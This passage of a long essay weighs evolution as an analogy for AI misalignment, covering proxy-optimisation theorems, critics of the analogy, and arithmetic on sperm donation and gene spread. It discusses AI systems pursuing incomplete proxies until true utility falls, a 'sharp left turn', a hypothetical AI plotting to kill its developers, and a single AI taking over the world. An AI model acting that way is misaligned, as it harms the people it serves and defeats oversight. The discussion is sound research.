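A more able agent is also better at the things people want from it, so it still isn't obvious why more ability should make matters worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) answer this with a mathematical model in which a person gives a robot an incomplete objective and the robot pursues it for ever. The mathematics doesn't depend on where the objective came from, so it would apply equally to an agent that got its incomplete objective from selection.

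In the model, the world has L attributes that matter, and true utility U rises with each of them. The robot's proxy utility depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so a cost function C, which rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources for something the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

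Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), has an example small enough to work through by hand. There are two attributes, x and y, with a floor of zero. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be no more than 20. For the human case, x might be status and y children raised, in an imaginary person who wants only status. The best possible state is x = y = 3.32, with a utility of 6.64. Suppose the agent starts at (3, 3), uses up the spare resources, and then takes from y to pay for x:

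| Stage | x (counted) | y (ignored) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources all spent on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of y given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

An agent too weak to get beyond the second row would look well aligned, because its own score and true utility have risen together. A stronger agent continues, and in the last step it gives up a whole unit of y for less than a tenth of a unit of x, because its score ignores y and so any gain in x justifies any loss of y. Other routes are possible, but they all reach the same end point.

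Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a larger example based on content recommendation. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Choosing a different pair of attributes for the proxy doesn't prevent the loss.

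### Neth's criticism of the model's condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that optimising an incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level. The result requires a condition called compactness. For every level of utility, the set of states that are within the resource limit and at least that good, leaving aside the floors, must be closed and bounded. This means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is worse than the chosen level. The floor of some attribute missing from the proxy must also be low enough. If the floor in the example were −5 instead of zero, the agent would end with x at 4.32, y at −5 and a true utility of −0.68.

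Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss when the floors are high. An agent that starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, also ends at 4.25, so its owner is slightly better off. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimising a proxy can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

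This second point is a particular problem for the comparison with evolution, because the number of gene copies can't fall below zero. If gene copies are the true utility, compactness fails and the theorem about unlimited loss doesn't apply to humans.

Neth replaces compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some ignored attribute is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than they are now. It holds for the agent that starts at (3, 3), because the most utility that agent can get with y at zero is 4.25, which is less than the 6 it has now. It fails for the agent that starts at (2, 2).

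Whether it holds for humans depends on what their drives leave out. A world without children would be a disaster for gene copies, but people have drives that respond to children, so children aren't an ignored attribute. The imaginary person who wants only status is therefore a poor model of most parents. Genomes come closer to being ignored, and in Soares's case of children on silicon they fall to their minimum. But at present people can't trade genomes away while keeping their children. Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run, not how quickly the harm arrives.

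Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the proxy leaves attributes out. They consider an agent that knows its environment and picks the best policy for any fixed objective based on outcomes. They note that an untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective. Under their conditions, preventing catastrophe without limiting the agent's abilities would require the designer to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Limiting those abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

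The theorem supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that danger comes from competence, but it applies only to agents that pursue a fixed objective about as well as possible. Humans don't do this, because they have competing drives and get tired. The theorem therefore can't show that human drives are bound to ruin human genes, nor can it be confirmed by the human record.

### Correcting the objective in time

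Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep changing the proxy. In the third row of the table, a small amount of resources spent on y would add four times as much true utility as the same amount spent on x. Someone who noticed this could tell the agent to pursue y for a while, and then change the instruction again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections like this can guarantee improvement if the agent wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react. Neth objects that the person used a proxy because some things were hard to measure, and this remedy would require measuring them.

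Selection doesn't have that difficulty because it acts on gene copies directly, so it could in time strengthen the wish for children, as Tekofsky expects. But selection alters human drives over many generations, whereas modern contraception became common within about two. AI developers can retrain a system in weeks, but they have no direct measure of whether its goals match theirs.

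## The views that evolution succeeded or had no target to miss

Yudkowsky and Soares take it as obvious that humans fall short of what evolution selected for. Some critics reply that humans are one of evolution's greatest successes. Others reply that selection never had an overall target, so humans can't have missed one.

### Scoring evolution by head count

Jacob Cannell argues that evolution succeeded in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for an AI's abilities suddenly extending far beyond anything its training covered, while its good behaviour does not. Soares's precedent is humans, who became intelligent enough to understand reproduction and then invented condoms. Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the same example. He judges any optimising process by its net result on its own objective, and by that measure he considers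 human intelligence a great success.

Cannell's measure is roughly the number of copies of the genes that define a species. He sets the scale so that a typical species of great ape scores 1 and an extinct species scores 0. He says humans score more than four orders of magnitude higher than the apes, or over 10,000. A head count gives a similar result. If a typical ape species had 400,000 members, eight billion people would score 20,000.

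Cannell accuses Soares of criticising one detail of a design while ignoring how well the whole design works. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thinks one that explicitly calculated how to spread its genes would have done badly on so little power. Evolution instead gave people several overlapping drives that approximate the objective of spreading genes. If all these drives began to fail too often, the few people who deliberately pursue descendants would become more common.

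Cannell would count it as a real failure if a species became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. He argues that if this happened often, archaeologists might have found ruins left by other species, such as elephant cities, and they haven't. He admits that people could never have observed their own extinction, but says they could have found traces of another species' extinction. This evidence is weak because, as a commenter on Cannell's post points out, human-like intelligence may be rare. In that case, there would be no ruins to find even if every species that acquired it was likely to die out.

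### His reply to the sperm-bank objection

Cannell argues that evolution should be judged by the most successful people, such as Genghis Khan and the men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, some of whom have committed serious crimes to do it. He is replying to the objection that men would queue outside sperm banks if evolution had succeeded. He says this judges evolution by the individual and counts anything below the maximum as failure. Selection tries many variants at once, and most of them have to fail for it to make progress. He compares this to gradient descent, which passes through many poor versions of a network on the way to a good one and is not judged by the versions it discards.

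Cannell debated this with a pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue from October 2023. TekhneMakre thinks the important question is whether a person would obviously have reproduced more just by trying. A stag that loses every fight has no young despite trying, but most men who ignore sperm banks could have had more children by going to one. Cannell answers that dying young and choosing not to reproduce are equivalent under selection. That is true, but the difference matters a great deal for working out what human drives aim at. The men are also hard to describe as failed variants in a varied population, because nearly all men share their lack of interest.

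Cannell uses geometry to explain how imperfect aims can still give a good result. One arrow points in the direction that would most increase gene copies. A second points in the direction in which human brains push the world, and its length represents their ability. The gain in copies is the length of the second arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two. Similarly, someone who walks ten kilometres at 60 degrees off course makes five kilometres of progress, while someone who walks one kilometre directly on course makes only one. Greater ability therefore increases the gain if the angle is fixed and less than 90 degrees.

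A commenter objected that the angle changes as ability grows. This can happen, as in Neth's example with two attributes, where the agent's early moves raised true utility and its later ones reduced it. Cannell says that his argument depends only on the principle that misalignment matters to the extent that it changes the net result, and not on the picture. But if the angle isn't fixed, a good result so far gives less reason to expect a good one from a more able agent.

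### Copies and shares of copies

TekhneMakre also objects to what Cannell counts. Selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, and a gene's share can rise while its species shrinks in number. In a comment on Cannell's post, TekhneMakre imagines a gene, A, whose carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but each copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Another gene, B, has the opposite effects. A takes over, even if the species goes extinct as a result, and B disappears.

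As a made-up example, let p be the share of the population that carries A, and suppose the population stays constant when each member leaves one offspring. Members without A leave 1.1 − 0.3p offspring each, and carriers leave 0.1 more. While A is rare, the population grows by about a tenth each generation. Because of the carriers' advantage, p rises to 1. Everyone then leaves 0.9 offspring, and the population shrinks by a tenth each generation.

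If fitness means copies relative to rivals, the growth of the human population is evidence of neither success nor failure, which is a serious problem for Cannell's score. Shares of the gene pool always add up to one, so when the population grew from a few million to eight billion, the gene versions that people carry could not all increase their share.

Cannell calls the exact definition a nitpick, since humans do well on any measure he considers reasonable. He also argues that selection works between groups and species, so a gene like A may eventually die out with its carriers. TekhneMakre accepts that this happens, but thinks competition between genes within a population accounts for nearly all of human design. On this view, Cannell has taken an extreme result of the search and declared it the target all along. TekhneMakre seems right about where human drives came from, though this doesn't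 make the species a failure in any ordinary sense.

Even a plain count depends on what one counts. According to *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, bacteria or trees arguably make up more of life than humans do. A commenter on Cannell's post prefers total body mass, by which cattle are the only mammals ahead of humans, and only because people breed them for food. One reply to the argument about bacteria and trees is to ask why it matters, since evolution also produced humans, who don't care about fitness.

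### The milder case for success

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* makes a more modest claim and gives no score. People who wanted only pleasure could spend all their time on drugs and protected sex. Its author, like dynomight, is struck that so many people choose to have children instead, and concludes that people are somehow pretty well aligned with what evolution selected for.

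The author offers some guesses about why. People who wanted only sex may have disappeared from the gene pool after discovering how to avoid pregnancy. Human reward may also have a ceiling, so that sixteen descendants feel no better than three. Such a ceiling would explain why people want some children but not as many as possible, which fits the decomposition argument at least as well as it fits the claim that evolution succeeded.

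The essay also treats human kindness as a success. People adopt children, pay for malaria nets on other continents and try to save tigers. This may encourage anyone who hopes that AI systems will be kind, but it counts against the claim that human aims match evolution's, because much of this kindness takes the giver's time or money and does nothing for the giver's genes. A commenter on the essay makes this point and adds that, measured against evolution's aims, human values seem to have drifted as human abilities grew.

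Another commenter thinks the assessment is far too generous. Besides making the usual point about sperm donation, the commenter says that a birth rate just below replacement differs from a birth rate of zero only in how long extinction takes. That is true if the rate never changes. But if women had 1.8 children each, and 2.1 would keep numbers steady, eight billion people would take about 150 generations to die out, and selection would act on them the whole time.

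### Whether success so far can last

TekhneMakre doubts that a large population reveals much about human aims. People develop technology for their own reasons, and the power it gives them temporarily increases their numbers. A species with quite different aims might also have taken up farming and medicine. TekhneMakre would judge what people want by what they do when they have more freedom to choose, and cites contraception and the lack of interest in donating sperm. TekhneMakre also feels revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre, and hopes for a future that no longer depends on DNA.

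Cannell argues that the word "temporarily" assumes what TekhneMakre is trying to prove, since people haven't abandoned their genes and a predicted disaster isn't evidence that disasters are likely. This is a fair complaint about some versions of the argument. But as TekhneMakre says in the dialogue, what people say and feel now is already historical evidence about their intentions.

A commenter on Cannell's post made the same point with an imaginary AI. If its developers could see from its internal workings that it was plotting to kill them, they would have good evidence of a problem even though they were still alive. Cannell agrees that observing such mental states would count as evidence. If so, it is hard to see why a person's present wish to leave biology behind shouldn't count too. Cannell partly shares that wish, writing that one would hope for "some decoupling eventually" between people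 and their genes, because the alternative is to keep multiplying for ever.

Whether such a future would be a failure depends on what evolution's objective was. Another commenter notes that history so far is equally consistent with optimisation for copies in DNA alone and optimisation for copies in either DNA or accurate simulations. If everyone uploaded their minds to computers, the number of copies would be zero under the first objective but might be higher than ever under the second. Cannell thinks the information matters rather than the molecule. The historical record can't settle this, just as the scores in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes could not show whether the agent had learned to seek doors or red things.

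Cannell also sets a low standard for success, which is avoiding extinction or near-extinction. He would count a future with a few million people as a partial success. When a commenter guessed that the future would contain about 1 per cent of the possible gene copies, Cannell did not consider this a failure. He points out that nobody calls a person with $100 billion a failure at being rich, even if the most anyone could own is perhaps $100 trillion.

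In the dialogue, he limits his optimism about AI. He says that evolution's success relied on large populations, in which individual deviations average out, so the comparison would not hold if a single AI suddenly took over the world. He likens that case to one medieval person gaining control of everything by magic, and gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well for human genes. He regards those odds as a high risk of doom.

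Averaging also helps only if individuals deviate in different directions. Nearly all people like sugar, so averaging across eight billion of them does not remove the preference. Similarly, a thousand AI systems that acquired the same mistaken goal from the same training would be no safer than one.

TekhneMakre ended the dialogue by withdrawing part of the original claim. A program that searches for fast computer chip layouts is optimising something, but it has no preferences about the rest of the world or the distant future. Evolution has none either, so people can't be misaligned with its values. TekhneMakre calls the human case "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected hard for one thing and produced a planner that pursues another. Cannell still calls evolution an optimiser, because it pushes gene pools in a consistent direction. As evidence, he cites how much easier DNA sequences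 are to compress than random ones, which he attributes to the long history of selection for fitness.

### Sotala's moths

Kaj Sotala denies that evolution consistently selected for any one thing. In his view, selection favours different traits in different circumstances, such as dark wings or concern for one's offspring. Fitness is a number that people calculate afterwards to measure how strongly selection favoured a trait.

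He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. One gene controls their colour, with a light version, B1, and a dark version, B2. The breeder has 100 moths and lets only those that look light enough breed. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 gametes (sperm or eggs) to the next generation.

| | B1B1 (light) | B1B2 (in between) | B2B2 (dark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moths at the start | 36 | 48 | 16 |
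| Share that breeds | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Moths that breed | 36 | 36 | 8 |
| B1 gametes | 3,600 | 1,800 | 0 |
| B2 gametes | 0 | 1,800 | 800 |

The population starts with 120 copies of B1, two in each light moth and one in each of the 48 intermediate moths, and 80 copies of B2. The 120 copies of B1 become 5,400, a fitness of 5,400 / 120 = 45. The 80 copies of B2 become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. B1's share of the gene pool rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. If the next generation mates at random and the breeder keeps the same rule, almost 84 per cent of moths will breed instead of 80 per cent, so average fitness also rises.

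Sotala thinks it odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the figures 45 and 32.5 only measure how much that preference helped B1. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the selecting. In England, predation by birds favoured light peppered moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the cities, and then light ones again when the air became cleaner.

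*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports the idea that fitness is a measure. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each one measures the intensity of selection. The basic theory of evolution can therefore do without the term "fitness".

However, a measure of selection can also describe what selection consistently favours. A commenter on Sotala's post argues that the breeder starts with a preferred colour and arranges for moths of that colour to survive, whereas in the wild the surroundings come first, and selection favours whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce there. Someone who knew only that selection was favouring dark moths couldn't have predicted that light ones would return when the air became cleaner, but someone could have predicted it by knowing that selection favours whatever leaves more copies and that birds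 eat the moths they can see.

### Trees that bear less fruit than bushes

Sotala also argues that selection sometimes lowers a population's average fitness. For example, a population of bushes might put most of its energy into fruit. Some then evolve trunks, which take energy to grow but let them shade their neighbours and take the neighbours' water and nutrients, so the trees spread. Once there are only trees, they shade one another and still spend energy on trunks, so they produce less fruit than the bushes did.

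Suppose that among bushes, a bush bears 10 fruits and a tree bears 12, while among trees, a bush bears 4 and a tree bears 7. A tree always bears more fruit than a bush in the same surroundings, yet as trees replace bushes, the yield falls from 10 fruits per plant to 7.

This example counts more against Cannell's score than against the idea that selection has a direction. The trees end up with fewer offspring each, so selection was not directed towards a large total. But the tree genes' share of the population rose at every stage, as TekhneMakre would predict.

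Sotala gives another example in which selection seems to reverse. Bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote kill off their competitors. Once only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, so they lose it, and later they lose the antidote too. Making the toxin then becomes an advantage again. A critic compares such shifts to training a program to play the board game Go. The program may learn a tactic early and drop it when its opponents learn the defence, although the aim was always to win. Sotala answers that the bacteria are more like a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, and then for winning again. The critic's comparison seems closer, because the bacteria that spread at each stage are the ones that leave more copies.

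### Whether people still want what selection favoured

Sotala also thinks that people still follow their evolved desires. Besides a desire for sex, people always needed desires to have children and to care for them, since a baby soon dies if nobody wants to look after it. The familiar story that contraception broke the link between sex and children leaves out these other desires, which people still have. He cites a 2022 study in which 78 per cent of people either had children or wanted them.

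Limiting the number of children isn't new either. Of 141 births during one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 ended in infanticide. Sotala argues that foragers generally have smaller families than farmers. He thinks people have always weighed children against the other things they evolved to want, and he takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained to care about human values would keep caring about them as it became more capable.

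One critic answers that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because by then the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. Sotala replies that he never meant they were equivalent. The critic also tells readers that they could have hundreds of children through sperm donation, and are able to work this out, yet are still sitting there reading comments. Sotala replies that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them. dynomight gives much the same explanation for why men don't donate. They disagree only about whether to call it a failure.

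The best reply is that human desires have lasted, but the same desire can produce very different behaviour. For most of history, people could do little about smallpox. They later eradicated it without needing any new desire, because curiosity, altruism and the fear of death were enough. Sotala answers that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to destroy a disease. No doubt they would, but this shows only that our motives would be familiar to them, not that those motives still have the same effect on gene copies.

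His argument would also mean that some clear failures don't count as failures. A maze agent that learned to seek red things and then ignores a blue door is still doing what its training reinforced, but it has failed if its designer wanted it to go to the door.

Sotala accepts that a trained system may drift some unknown distance from what its designer intended. He denies only that the human record shows the drift will be catastrophic. The critic who raised the smallpox example replies that the argument never claimed more than Sotala accepts.

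### Genes that compete inside one body

Cosmides and Tooby deny that the same outcome would be best for all the genes in a body, and there are clear cases in which those genes conflict. Anyone who talks about what would be best for "the genes" is assuming that one outcome would be best for all of them.

The way the body makes sperm and eggs usually prevents genes from spreading at the expense of the body's other genes. A person has two copies of most genes, and each sperm or egg receives one of them, with equal chances. A gene therefore usually spreads by helping the body to reproduce or by helping relatives. The process also shuffles genes into new combinations, which makes it hard for a few genes to stay together long enough to benefit at the expense of the rest.

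Some genes get into more than half of the sperm or eggs, and people often call them gene drives. One kind produces a poison along with an antidote, and kills sperm that lack the antidote. Suppose a male makes 100 sperm, 50 with the drive and 50 without, and the poison kills 40 of those without it. The drive is now in 50 of the remaining 60, or 83 per cent. Suppose the damage also costs the male a tenth of his offspring. For each offspring he would otherwise have had, he now passes on:

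- 0.83 × 0.9 = 0.75 copies of the drive, up from 0.5
- 0.17 × 0.9 = 0.15 copies of the rival version, down from 0.5
- 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 copies of a typical gene elsewhere in his body, down from 0.5.

The drive spreads even though it harms the male and nearly all his other genes, so selection also favours genes that suppress it. Mice have a cluster of genes that works roughly like this.

Genes within a foetus can conflict because its mother's later children may have a different father. The genes it inherits from its father do best if it takes more than its share of her nutrients, while the genes it inherits from her do best if she provides for all her children equally. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have their own genes, which in many species pass to offspring only through the egg. In some plants that make both pollen and eggs, certain mitochondria ruin the pollen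 and spread because the plant then makes more eggs.

One commenter on Cannell's post cited such conflicts to argue against measuring success by a gene's share, since a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. Another asked by what standard this was a failure, since avoiding extinction isn't a goal of evolution. The outcome is certainly bad for the species and for most of its other genes, but selection never favoured them.

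Human children inherit their mitochondria from their mother, so egg donation spreads a woman's mitochondrial genes, but sperm donation doesn't spread a man's, however many children he has. Mitochondria, however, hold only a tiny fraction of a person's genes. Each of a sperm donor's other gene versions passes to half of his children on average, so donating spreads almost all of his genes together. Such conflicts between genes make "the genes' interests" an imprecise expression, but one can still say whether donating would spread a man's genes.

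### What each view leaves of the decomposition argument

If Cannell is right, there was no failure. The drives for food, sex, status and children together produced eight billion people, and empty sperm banks show only that the total could have been higher. dynomight could accept this, because Cannell doesn't claim that people leave as many copies of their genes as possible. They would still disagree about how much it matters when subgoals only approximate the overall goal.

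If Sotala is right, evolution never had a goal of copying genes that it could break into subgoals. Selection favoured the desire for children itself, in the conditions where it was advantageous, so it makes no sense to say that evolution chose the wrong subgoals. People still lack interest in donation, and TekhneMakre's description of them as selection-misaligned describes this without giving evolution a goal. An AI developer does have a goal, though, and so can choose the wrong subgoals.

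## How many gene copies sperm donation would add

Nearly everyone in the dispute mentions men who don't donate to sperm banks, but hardly anyone works out how many gene copies those men give up. The number could be hundreds per man or less than one. dynomight's conclusion that evolution failed mainly in its choice of subgoals holds only if the number is large.

The sperm bank example predates the debate about AI. Symons used it in a 1992 chapter, *On the Use and Misuse of Darwinism in the Study of Human Behavior*. He suggested that if people wanted to maximise their fitness, men would compete fiercely to make deposits at sperm banks, and the banks would have to watch for male staff who slipped in their own. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same point in *How the Mind Works* (1997) and added that women would plead with clinics to take their eggs. Both were arguing only that people don't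 aim at fitness, so neither needed to estimate how many gene copies donation would add.

### The man who may have a thousand children

The Dutch donor in dynomight's essay is Jonathan Meijer, who began donating in 2007. The fullest account of his numbers is *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2023), the summons from Stichting Donorkind, a charity for donor-conceived people that took him to court. The summons presents one side's case, so the source of each figure matters.

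The firmest count of Meijer's donor children is at least 102, from at least eleven Dutch clinics between 2007 and 2017. The Dutch health ministry commissioned it after a tip from a group of mothers. Dutch mothers had traced 234 of his children by 2021, and later 287. Meijer, who claims to keep track of every birth, gave his total as 250 in February 2021, 350 that June and 550 by early 2023.

The figure of 1,000 children is the top of an estimate and has not been confirmed by a count. In 2021 Stichting Donorkind estimated from Meijer's habits that he could in theory have between 800 and 1,000 children. Much of the uncertainty is about how many were conceived through Cryos, a Danish sperm bank where he donated under a false name. The charity multiplies about 200 donations by 15 straws of sperm each and a 15 per cent success rate, which gives 450 children. Meijer himself guesses 40 to 50, partly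 because sperm loses quality in transit.

The judges who ordered him to stop in April 2023 put the total at 550 to 600, according to Medical Xpress' *Dutch court orders semen donor to stop after 550 children* (2023). Nobody knows how many children he has abroad, and DW's *Dutch court orders sperm donor to stop after 550 children* adds that he evaded the rules because there was no central register of donors. A Netflix documentary later claimed 3,000, but he still insists on 550, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). A reasonable working figure is 550, though the true number is probably higher, because when he lied to parents about his numbers, he understated them.

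Other cases have come to light since. The UK's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, cites a 2025 BBC report of a judge's warning about a man who "fathered 180 children". The Dutch government acknowledged that several donors had exceeded the professional limit since 2004 (Paulusma, Bushoff and Karremans 2025, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). In a file, the Dutch health ministry (Ministerie van VWS) lowered the count of donors over the limit from 101 to 85. Officials based that count on positive pregnancy tests, so they included miscarriages and counted twins once.

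A man can pass the limit without trying if clinics keep using his sperm, so men like these did not necessarily set out to have huge families. *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context*, a Dutch law journal article, cites a June 2025 news report that one popular clinic had deliberately created mass donors for years.

A sperm donor can pass on any gene he carries. In June 2025, ANP's *Donorkind vreest dat meer kinderen zaaddonor genmutatie hebben* (2025) reported that the charity Donorkind feared more Dutch children had inherited a mutation from their donor that raises the risk of cancer. Such a mutation can spread through a sperm bank without making men more likely to donate.

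### From children to copies

A child gets half of its genes from each parent, so two children carry the equivalent of one copy of a parent's genome. Meijer's 550 children therefore carry the equivalent of 275 copies of his. A father of two has the equivalent of one copy in his children, which is just enough to keep his genes' share steady if the population isn't growing.

| Meijer's children | Basis | Genome copies |
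|---|---|---|
| At least 102 | Count at Dutch clinics | 51 |
| 287 | Traced by Dutch mothers | about 144 |
| 550 | His own figure | 275 |
| 800–1,000 | Stichting Donorkind's theoretical estimate | 400–500 |
| 3,000 | Netflix documentary | 1,500 |

Even the figure in the lowest row is far beyond what a man could achieve by helping relatives. A full sibling's child carries a quarter of his genes on average, so to match 102 donor children he would have to help his siblings have 204 extra children.

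### Eggs are harder to give

A woman could not donate eggs on the scale that Meijer donated sperm. An egg donor takes drugs to stimulate her ovaries and then has a procedure to collect the eggs. About a third of women who do this for IVF develop mild ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, a reaction to the drugs, but severe cases are rare. In written evidence to a committee of MPs, the HFEA reports that about 17,500 women donated eggs in the UK between 1991 and 2022. They averaged 1.4 cycles each, and fewer than one in a hundred went through more than five.

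Donating sperm is easier than donating eggs. According to HFEA's *Donating your sperm*, a donor normally visits a clinic once a week for three to six months. The compensation reflects this difference, at up to £985 per cycle for eggs and £45 per visit for sperm. At the rates Stichting Donorkind used for Cryos, one visit would be enough for 2.25 children, and six months of weekly visits for 58. Those rates may be far too high, but a tenth of that output would still be about six children.

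In practice, donors add fewer copies. HFEA's *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022) reports over 4,100 births from donation in the UK in 2019. Donor sperm accounted for over 2,800 and donor embryos for over 200, which leaves about 1,100 from donor eggs. HFEA's *Key facts and statistics* lists 841 new sperm donors and 1,495 new egg donors that year. Dividing births by new donors gives 3.3 children per sperm donor and 0.7 per egg donor, or about 1.7 and 0.4 copies of the donor's genome. On these averages, a woman would leave more copies by having one more child herself than by donating eggs, though donating would take far less of her time.

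### What happens when many men donate

The sperm donors' 3.3 children are so many only because so few men donate. Let D be the number of births from donor sperm in a year, and n the number of new donors who share them. The average donor then has D/n children. D depends on how many people want to conceive with donated sperm, and extra donors don't create many extra recipients. If D stays at 2,800 while n rises, the return collapses:

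| New donors (n) | Children per donor (D/n) | Genome copies per donor |
|---|---|---|
| 841 (UK, 2019) | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2,800 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 |

The first row is approximate because some of a year's births come from men who registered earlier, and because clinics had imported the sperm of about half of the new donors in 2020, who may well have children in other countries too. Demand is also growing. The number of UK patients seeking treatment with donor eggs or sperm rose from about 5,200 in 2013 to 9,200 in 2023. But even if D were ten times as large, a million donors would average only 0.028 children each.

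Five men with 550 children each would meet the UK's entire demand for a year, so only a few men could donate on Meijer's scale.

In 2019, 1 in 170 UK births came from donation of some kind, which implies about 700,000 births in total, so donor sperm accounted for about 1 in 250. If every man donated, and men average two children over their lives, an equal share of the donor-sperm births would be 0.008 of a child each. Every child has exactly one biological father, so unless donation increases total births, one donor's extra children are children that other men didn't father.

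Legal caps also limit the return for individual donors. In the UK, clinics may use a donor's sperm to create at most ten families, with no limit on the number of children in each. A donor who reached the cap with two children per family would have 20, worth ten genomes, which is high by ordinary standards but far below 275. Dutch guidelines set a limit of 25 children in 12 families. Meijer exceeded it by going from clinic to clinic, using Cryos, which has no maximum, and meeting women through websites. Papers of the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house, show that Dutch lawmakers have since worked on central monitoring of the maximum. Imported sperm still worries them, and Ministerie van VWS's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026) refers to recent developments in conception with foreign donor sperm.

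Many men would never reach the cap. Informal estimates suggest that sperm banks accept 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, and that recipients pass over a substantial share of the men accepted. If an applicant has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance and the average donor produces 3.3 children, an application would produce about 0.17 children on average.

### How fast a gene for donating would spread

dynomight says that if any genes make people donate, the pressure for them to spread "must be astronomical". That depends on how reliably they do it, since most carriers of a gene that encourages donation might never go near a clinic.

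Suppose a gene raises a man's chance of becoming a donor with 100 children by 0.001, or one in a thousand. The calculation goes like this:

1. Male carriers gain 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 children on average.
2. If men otherwise average 2 children, male carriers have 2.1, a gain of 5 per cent.
3. Half of the carriers are women, in whom the gene has no effect, so its average advantage is 2.5 per cent.
4. The ratio of this gene version to its rivals therefore grows by a factor of 1.025 each generation. To go from one in a million to half the population's gene pool, the ratio has to grow about a millionfold, and 1.025 multiplied by itself 560 times is roughly a million.

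At 25 years per generation, 560 generations take 14,000 years, which is longer than people have farmed. Sperm banks have existed for about three generations. In that time, the gene would have risen from 1 in a million to about 1.08 in a million, a change too small to notice. A new mutation with this advantage would probably die out by chance while it still had only a few carriers.

Assuming 100 children per donor is already generous, because the UK average is 3.3. With that average, the imaginary gene's advantage would shrink to about 0.08 per cent, and it would take almost 17,000 generations to spread as far. The UK has had about 400 new domestic sperm donors a year since 2012 and about 350,000 boys born each year, which suggests that roughly one man in 900 ever becomes a donor. The gene would about double that chance, which is a large effect for one gene to have on a complicated decision.

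Stronger genes would spread much faster, at least on paper. The table keeps the reward at 100 children and changes only the gene's effect on a man's chance of becoming a donor:

| Added chance of becoming a donor | Extra children per male carrier | Gene's advantage per generation | Generations from one in a million to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 2.5% | 560 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 25% | 62 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 250% | 11 |
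| 1 | 100 | 2,500% | 4 |

The advantage in the last row is "astronomical", but it assumes that recipients never run out. In the UK, 28 donors like those in the last row could meet the entire demand of 2,800 births a year. If every male carrier became such a donor, they would meet that demand once about 1 man in 12,500 carried the gene. The weak gene in the first row would reach the same limit once about 8 per cent of men carried it. Beyond that limit, more carriers would only divide the same births among more donors, and the advantage would fall.

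So dynomight's claim is right about a gene that reliably makes men prolific donors, as long as it stays rare, but not about a gene that only makes donating somewhat more likely. The second kind of gene seems much more plausible.

### What a man who wanted copies would do

The idea that men want gene copies still fails, because a man deciding whether to donate only needs to know what he would gain now, not what would happen if all men donated. Once a UK clinic accepts him, 13 to 26 short visits produce 3.3 children on average, and he doesn't have to raise or pay for them. To leave as many gene copies in the usual way, he would have to raise three or four children.

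If men wanted copies of their genes, they would keep applying to donate sperm until the expected number of children per donor was barely worth the effort. The UK would have hundreds of thousands of donors, each averaging a tiny fraction of a child. Instead, the UK has a shortage. The number of UK-based donors has stayed flat while demand has grown, clinics have made up the difference with imports, and about a quarter of patients in the HFEA's survey found it hard to get donor eggs, sperm or embryos. This shortage is better evidence than Meijer's total that no common human drive aims at gene copies, because it doesn't depend on anyone having hundreds of children.

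Men have reasons not to donate sperm. Since 2005 the law has allowed most people conceived from new donations to learn their donor's name at 18, and few men know whether a clinic would accept them. But a man who cared about gene copies as much as most people care about status would put up with being contacted by an adult stranger, and he would at least get tested to find out whether he could donate.

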